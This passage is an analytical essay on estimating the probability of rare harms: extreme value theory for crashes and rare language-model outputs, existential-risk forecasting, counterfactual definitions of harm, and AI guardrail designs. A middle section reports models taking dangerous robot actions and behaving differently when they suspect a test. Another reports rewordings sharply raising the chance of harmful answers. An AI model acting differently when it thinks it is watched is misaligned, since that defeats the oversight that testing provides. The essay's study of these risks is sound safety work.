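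Good calibration on common cases does not establish that predictions of rare harms are accurate. Neither does the company's clean log, because a log with no catastrophes would be almost as likely at a rate of one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. A better test is to predict the rare events from the common ones using a stated rule, then check the predictions in a field where somebody can count both.

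### The formula for extreme events

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than those on record, such as a flood higher than any yet measured. It needs a severity measure X that reaches the harm at a known level. The analyst picks a high threshold u and studies only the cases above it. If the cases are independent and come from one distribution, then under fairly general conditions the amount by which they exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

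P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far cases typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, anything beyond u − σ/ξ has a probability of zero.

Road safety researchers often use time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Suppose a near miss is any encounter in which this time falls below 1.5 seconds. A crash is the point where it reaches zero, so y is 1.5. With σ = 0.4, the chance that a near miss is a crash depends heavily on the shape:

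| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| −0.2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,536 |
| −0.3 | 0 |

At a junction with 2,000 near misses a year, a shape parameter ξ of −0.2 implies about two crashes a year, while a ξ of −0.3 implies that crashes cannot happen. A fit to 100 near misses gives ξ a standard error of about 0.08, so the data could not reliably distinguish the two values.

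*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that the method also assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. Near misses cannot confirm this assumption, however many are recorded, because they all fall within the observed range.

### Near misses and crashes

The method appeals to traffic researchers because it requires no crash records. Near misses are common enough to collect in days, while a junction may have one crash a year. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes the method's premise explicit by treating near misses and collisions as points on one spectrum, with collisions at the extreme end.

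Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash frequencies predicted from simulated near misses with police records for five junctions in Leeds. The junctions had 17 recorded crashes in total over three years. A model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled the simulated vehicles, and they simulated the morning peak hour five times for each junction.

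When they fitted a tail to each of the five repetitions and averaged the predictions, the average fell within the 95% interval for the actual crash rate at all five junctions. At the junction with the most crashes, they predicted 4.25 a year and the police had recorded 2.67. At the one with the fewest, they predicted 0.49 and the police had recorded 0.33. But when they pooled the repetitions and fitted a single tail, the prediction fell within the interval at only three of the five junctions. They predicted 0.00 crashes a year at one junction that had had two in three years.

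This is encouraging but weak evidence. With so few crashes, the intervals are wide enough that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. Liu and colleagues' formula also treats every hour of the year like the morning peak. It has no term for the number of near misses, although the fitted tail gives a probability per near miss.

Liu and colleagues also tested a traditional simulator, whose cars follow fixed rules. It gave only zero or invalid predictions, so the near misses have to be realistic. The learned simulator's near misses resembled field measurements, but its crashes did not resemble real ones. At the junction with 2.67 crashes a year, it produced crashes at a rate of 47,304 a year, about 18,000 times too many, and at three other junctions it produced none. Liu and colleagues think this is because the training data contained many near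 misses and hardly any crashes.

### Rare outputs of language models

A developer may test a language model on 1,000 prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to this gap. Their severity measure is a prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with a specified output. It can be calculated even when the output never appears in testing. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that for high scores

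ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the ten highest scores in the test.

Under this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of about one in 1,000. The logarithm has halved, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast probability is then about 3% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 18% for the worst in 100,000.

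Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

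They also tried extrapolating from typical behaviour by fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the tested prompts. This predicted the extremes poorly, while extrapolating from the ten highest scores worked fairly well. The bell curve underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the other method. The gap was wider when they forecast how often a prompt would exceed a dangerous level that no test prompt had reached. The bell-curve forecasts were then wrong by an average factor of at least 2,000, compared with a factor of six or seven for forecasts based on the ten highest scores.

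All of these forecasts were about more prompts from the same source. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a change of wording can matter. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a given prompt gets a harmful answer, steering the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

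They then had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most dangerous rewording. A very low estimate for one prompt therefore gives little assurance about another prompt with the same meaning.

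Angell and colleagues reply that estimates for many prompts can still predict the worst case among unseen ones. They used a random 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But each request had 25 versions, so almost every request in the 70% also had a version in the 30%. The test therefore covered new wordings of familiar requests, in a set little more than twice as large as the one used to make the predictions.

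For still rarer outputs, even scoring the estimates is difficult. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹². An estimate of one in 100,000 has a squared error 81 times as large, although zero is usually the more dangerous mistake. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a different loss for a true probability q and an estimate p:

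∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, tenfold errors in either direction give the same loss at α = 1.5, while at α = 2 the underestimate gives nearly five times the loss of the overestimate. The loss is proper, meaning that reporting one's true estimate is always the best strategy.

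Parulekar and Liu tested several methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a small language model with one to four layers. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and earlier researchers had measured them with 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the token often found none and returned zero. Another method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Checking it only at 10⁻⁵ would therefore have made it seem more accurate at 10⁻⁹ than it was.

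Parulekar and Liu's method had less bias but more scatter. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and the overestimating method did best when underestimates were penalized much more. When an event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, so even the measured ground truth is uncertain.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of them produce extremely repetitive ones. They make each estimate in stages. For example, they might keep the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, generate similar prompts, and again keep the tenth with the longest answers. After four such stages, the remaining prompts represent one in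 10,000 of the original distribution. If 30% of them produce answers longer than the final limit, the estimated probability is 0.003%.

The original distribution consists of random draws converted into text using another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

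All four studies measure how often an output occurs under a chosen distribution of prompts. None measures damage in the world, which also depends on who sends the prompt and what happens next. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000, the probability of damage could be nearly as high or thousands of times lower. In most of Jones and colleagues' misuse tests, the output was a fixed sentence or keyword. In Angell and colleagues' tests, another language model judged whether an answer was harmful, so its errors affect both the estimates and the figures used to check them.

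### Forecasters with a good record

People also estimate the risk of catastrophes by judgement, and it seems natural to trust those whose earlier predictions came true. One way to check this is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were specialists in global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

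The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the higher or lower risk estimates.

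The result does not show that skill at short-term forecasting is useless for long-term risks, because there are no outcomes yet for long-term forecasts. The 38 questions may also have been poor tests of the relevant skill. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of only 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. This does not necessarily support the specialists' greater concern about AI, because a person can expect fast progress and still think extinction unlikely.

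Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two groups make similar predictions for the next few years, the events of those years cannot show which group is right about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, but they will help show which group is right only where the groups' predictions differ.

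Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how people are asked for them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that practised forecasters were probably less affected, but that there was little research on low-probability forecasts.

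### Behaviour in tests and in use

A forecast from test results also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested this assumption for six models that can control robots. Each of the 11 tasks combined a harmless-sounding instruction with a hidden hazard, such as a request to mix two liquids that turn out to be bleach and acid. The models faced the same tasks in settings that ranged from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

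The models took the dangerous action in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% with the simulated arm. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable change. In chat, DeepSeek's model had looked about as safe as OpenAI's. These harms were frequent enough to count in both settings, but results in one setting still predicted results in the other poorly. For rare harms, a test would usually be too small to reveal such a change.

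A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Alt examined the written reasoning where it was visible and found that each of the three open-weight models took dangerous actions less often in episodes where its reasoning suggested suspicion. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. If suspicion causes the difference and is absent in real use, a test in which this model was always suspicious would give a rate of 24% when the rate in use was 39%. If it was suspicious in a fifth of test episodes, the test would give 36%, much closer to the rate in use.

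The comparison does not establish the cause, because the mix of settings could explain part of the gap. Suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes with visible reasoning in the single-answer settings, compared with 6% in the settings where the model acted step by step, and the single-answer settings also had fewer dangerous actions overall. Alt found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation and poured the bleach anyway. Reasoning was mostly unavailable for OpenAI's models.

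### Greater intensity or a new mechanism

Extrapolating from mild events to a rare harm is reasonable when the same process produces both and the harm is only a more intense version. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) observes that a rear-end near miss easily becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. Reaction times and braking vary continuously, so the frequency of near misses is evidence about the frequency of slightly worse encounters. It is much weaker evidence about crashes in which the driver falls asleep and never brakes, because these can happen without earlier near misses.

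The company could look for a similar measure, such as the hours of work staff would lose by restoring the latest backup after each accidental deletion. Losses of one hour, five hours and a day lie on one scale, and with enough of them the company could fit a tail to estimate the chance of losing a month's work. Its 12 minor harms are too few. A tail fitted to such losses would also miss a command that revokes the encryption key for the customer records, because that makes every record unreadable at once.

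The overall rate of catastrophe is the sum of the rates from each mechanism, and a fitted tail estimates only one of them. Suppose the tail for lost work implies a catastrophe in one action per billion. With no catastrophes in the 9,700 logged actions, the rate from other mechanisms could still be up to 0.031% by the rule of three, so the upper limit on the total hardly changes. To claim a much lower total, the company needs evidence that other mechanisms are absent or rare, which might come from an engineer's inspection of the system or from tests of its parts.

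Extending a fitted tail to blocked actions also requires assuming that harm continues to change above the guardrail's threshold as it did below. This may be reasonable when the actions differ only in degree, such as deleting 100 files instead of ten. But the harm can also jump abruptly, as when a single mistyped character turns a command to empty one folder into one that erases the whole disk.

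## Which question about harm the label is meant to answer

A harm label depends on whether an action "led to" a harm, which can be ambiguous. If a server fails an hour after an agent updates it, the update may have broken it, or the server may have been about to fail anyway. This ambiguity matters only when blocking the action has risks of its own. In that case, a guardrail could estimate any of three quantities, each of which needs different labels.

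### Three quantities

Besides Y(execute), each action has a second potential outcome, Y(block), which is 1 if a bad outcome would follow blocking it. A guardrail could estimate:

- the risk of executing, P(Y(execute) = 1);
- the change in risk compared with blocking, P(Y(execute) = 1) − P(Y(block) = 1);
- the probability of making things worse, P(Y(execute) = 1 and Y(block) = 0), which is the share of cases that would go badly if the agent acted and well if it did not.

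Estimating the risk of harm when an action is executed requires outcomes of executed actions. Estimating how much execution changes that risk also requires outcomes of comparable blocked actions. A randomised experiment can supply both kinds of outcome, because they can come from different cases. The probability that executing an action makes things worse depends on what would happen in the same case if the action were executed and if it were blocked, and nobody can observe both.

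Suppose the company decides at random whether its agent installs or postpones each of many security updates. Servers fail within a week after 4% of installations and 6% of postponements. A guardrail that blocks any action with a failure risk above 1% would block the updates. But installing them lowers the risk by two percentage points, so a guardrail that compared installing with postponing would allow them.

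The probability that installing the update causes a server to fail when it otherwise wouldn't have could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. At one extreme, every server that fails after the update would have failed anyway, and the update prevents failures in another 2% of servers. At the other, the update causes 4% of servers to fail and prevents failures in a different 6%.

### What a randomised trial leaves open

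In *What's the Harm?*, Nathan Kallus gives the example of a company that shows users one of two versions of a website at random, and half of the users click in each group. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked on the old version from clicking and led all the others to click. The fraction harmed is therefore between 0% and 50%, and a larger trial cannot narrow that range. If each user's two potential outcomes were independent coin tosses, the average effect would be zero and a quarter of users would be worse off.

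Kallus proves that data can determine the fraction harmed exactly only if, for almost every kind of case, the outcome of at least one of the two actions is certain. Otherwise the best an analyst can do is to calculate the tightest possible bounds. Write r₁(x) for the risk of a bad outcome with the action among cases with features x, and r₀(x) for the risk without it. Then

lowest fraction harmed = average of max(r₁(X) − r₀(X), 0),

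highest fraction harmed = average of min(r₁(X), 1 − r₀(X)).

If the action raises the risk of a bad outcome in a group by ten percentage points, it must harm at least 10% of that group. The share it harms cannot exceed either the share who would do badly with it or the share who would do well without it.

Features of the cases can narrow the bounds a great deal. Suppose half of the website's users are regulars, half are newcomers, and the overall click rate is 50% for both versions. If 90% of regulars and 10% of newcomers click on each version, the new version harms at most 10% of users. If instead 90% of regulars click on the old version and 10% on the new one, and newcomers do the reverse, the new version harms between 40% and 50% of users.

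In the second scenario, the website could show each group the version it prefers. Kallus's bounds then put the share of users who would have done better with the other version between 0% and 10%. He shows that it is always possible that the best rule of this kind harms nobody, but that data can rarely confirm it.

Unlike the worst-case bounds on blocked actions, this range remains even when a trial has measured outcomes for both actions. Calculating the range also requires ignorability and positivity, so it can't be done with data from a guardrail that uses a fixed threshold.

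### Harm measured against a default action

Some researchers think the probability of making things worse is important enough to estimate anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. They use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected, and define the expected harm of an action as

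h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))].

Only cases that would have gone better under the default count towards h. For a yes-or-no outcome, with blocking as the default, h is the probability that allowing the action leads to a worse outcome than blocking it would.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but Treatment 1 harms nobody, while half of the patients Treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. To reflect this, they subtract λh from the expected utility, where h is the harm and λ sets its extra weight.

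They also argue that a system has to reason about these counterfactuals to avoid harm reliably. Most machine learning systems maximise a score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. A designer could make such a system avoid Treatment 2 by giving deaths after it a worse score, but that score would stay fixed even if the share of those deaths caused by the treatment changed. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any score of this kind, some change in how outcomes follow from actions would make the system choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less harm. The proof requires only that the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes.

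The theorem does not show that such a change is likely, and it relies on the paper's definition of harm. It matters little to someone who cares only about how many patients survive, because the two treatments save equal numbers.

Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of how the drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms. Lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average effect reduced that effect by 2% and expected harm by 90%. The harm figure cannot be calculated from the trial data alone, because they do not show how the same patient would have done on a different dose. It also depends on the model's assumption that a patient's individual response and random variation carry over from one dose to another.

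*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar definition to experts who use prediction sets. A set harms an expert who would have been right alone but is wrong when using it, and the method is designed to keep the expected harm below a chosen limit.

### Harm measured against a default outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

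Beckers and colleagues' test of causation differs from asking what would otherwise have happened. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still harmed him. An agent might likewise delete a file a minute before a failing disk would have destroyed it. Under the simple comparison with a default action, the deletion does no harm, while Beckers and colleagues would find that it caused the loss. Two people could therefore know both potential outcomes and still label the deletion differently. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more complicated version of their definition.

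The default level also distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in countries where they don't.

The two accounts give different figures for the treatments above. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes being cured as the default. Treatment 2 then harms everyone who dies after it, which is 20% of patients, because it kills them before the disease can. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of those, assuming that a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent.

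Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Judged on harm alone, letting half the patients die would then be better than Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues' full formula also counts benefits. Treatment 2 raises recovery by 30 points and harms 10% of patients, so the formula favours no treatment only if the harm weight λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in the aripiprazole study, so the objection applies to weights they considered reasonable. A guardrail that treats blocking as the default has the same problem, because blocking then counts as harmless by definition.

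Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for models like the drug-dose model. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is computationally hard, but expect practical cases to involve few variables.

### Whether decisions need counterfactuals

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject the use of counterfactuals in treatment decisions. They argue that a doctor needs to know only how likely recovery is with and without treatment. If 49% of similar patients recover with treatment and 21% recover without it, the doctor should treat. Choosing the option with the higher recovery rate would produce at least as many recoveries as any other rule based on the same information.

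Such a trial shows only that the probability of harm is between 0% and 21%. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, whose proposal Dawid and Senn criticise, narrow the range by adding records of patients who chose their own treatment. In one of their examples, the combined data imply that treatment would save 49% of men and kill another 21% who would have recovered without it. A doctor who required benefits to be at least three times as common as harms would treat none of these men. Their recovery rate would then fall from 49% to 21%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call that ethical.

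In the same example, following each man's own choice about treatment would raise recovery to 70%. Of the 70% of men who would choose treatment, 70% recover with it and none without it. Of the 30% who would refuse, 70% recover without it and none with it. Dawid and Senn conclude that observing a feature of the patient, such as this preference, is better than estimating a probability of harm. Similarly, the company would gain more from listing a folder's contents before deleting it than from estimating how often deletions make things worse.

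Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, define harm in a way that fits this view. A treatment does "interventionist harm" if its expected utility is lower than the alternative's for patients with the same relevant known features. An experiment can measure this difference. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that medicine accepts a new treatment that is no worse on average than the old one, even though some patients may do worse on it. A doctor who prescribes it can still meet the standard of due care.

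Other critics argue that counterfactual rules are irrational. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a forced choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a one-in-six chance of death and the other with a one-in-seven chance. They show that a rule that gives half credit for lives saved by choosing the safer game can recommend the more dangerous one. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that choosing the higher risk can be reasonable in other settings with the same probabilities. Suppose one in six defendants is rearrested after release without bail and one in seven after a judge sets cash bail. If the two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks harm caused by the state is twice as bad as harm it fails to prevent could reasonably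 release them without bail. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they are defined over both potential outcomes.

That answers the charge of incoherence, but the labels are still missing. The rates would be the same if bail never caused a rearrest and prevented one for 2.4% of defendants, and the same judge should then impose it. No trial can distinguish this case from the independent one. Koch and colleagues accept that experiments can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility only when the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome, and the judge's rule does not have that form.

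### What guardrails estimate

Some guardrails for AI agents predict the risk of executing an action but not the risk of blocking it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) studies systems in which a language model predicts whether an action will lead to a risky state. It checks the predictions against labels based on what happened next in recorded runs. Such a label can show that the situation was risky three actions later, but not whether it would have been risky without the first action.

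Zhao and colleagues also found that letting the guardrail block actions in office-style tasks raised the safety score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 but lowered its task completion score from 89.8 to 85.2. Leaving a task unfinished is often only a nuisance, but it can be dangerous if the task is a security update.

The credible-set guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 also bounds the risk of executing an action. They require only that harm be a yes-or-no event, which leaves the choice between Richens's and Beckers's definitions to whoever defines the event. If the event is "this action made things worse", its label can't be observed directly.

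LawZero's newer design for Scientist AI compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so it estimates the change in risk. Write p₁ for the probability of harm if the system releases the answer and p₀ for the probability if it does not. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the system withholds the answer if

ln[p₁/(1−p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1−p₀)] > α,

where α is a chosen threshold. In LawZero's example of a question about a toxin, p₁ is 30%. If p₀ were 1%, the left side would be 3.7. If p₀ were 29%, perhaps because the user could easily find the answer elsewhere, it would be 0.05. With α set to 1, the system would withhold the answer in the first case and release it in the second.

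This scale measures relative changes in the odds, so a larger increase on it can mean fewer added harms. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44. With α at 1, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds more than 10,000 times as much risk. Designers who want to limit the number of harms would need a separate limit on the difference p₁ − p₀.

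The design treats releasing an answer as an intervention, so the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released this answer. That may differ from what usually happens after similar answers. Simply comparing past cases could mislead, because a guardrail withholds the answers it rates most dangerous. Harm might therefore be more common after withheld answers than after released ones, even if withholding always reduced the risk.

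Comparing the two risks, p₁ and p₀, does not show who is harmed. If some medical advice would save as many people as it killed, the risks would be equal and the system would release it. Dawid and Senn's argument gives no reason to object to this, but Richens and colleagues' rule would penalise the deaths it caused.

### The labels that remain missing

For a guardrail with a fixed threshold, the missing labels depend on the question:

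| Quantity | Missing for executed actions | Missing for blocked actions | If the company randomised both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of executing | Nothing | Y(execute) | Can be estimated |
| Change in risk | Y(block) | Y(execute) | Can be estimated |
| Probability of making things worse | Y(block) | Y(execute) | Bounds only |

The company could collect some of these labels with little effort. Its log does not record what happened after the guardrail blocked an action, such as whether a server that missed an update later failed. Recording this would supply Y(block) for all 300 blocked actions. The company could also block a small random share of the actions it normally executes, to see what happens without them. For most routine work, this is much safer than releasing blocked actions at random, although it could be dangerous for urgent repairs.

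The risk of blocking limits how much the choice of question matters. The probability of making things worse is never higher than the risk of executing and never lower than the change in risk. Those two bounds differ by exactly P(Y(block) = 1), so all three quantities lie within that distance of one another. If the chance of losing the customer records after blocking a command is one in a million, the three answers differ by at most one in a million. Almost all of the uncertainty then comes from the missing Y(execute), which we can't learn by choosing a definition of harm. For the security updates, where postponing carries a 6% risk, whether the guardrail should let the agent install them depends on which question we choose.
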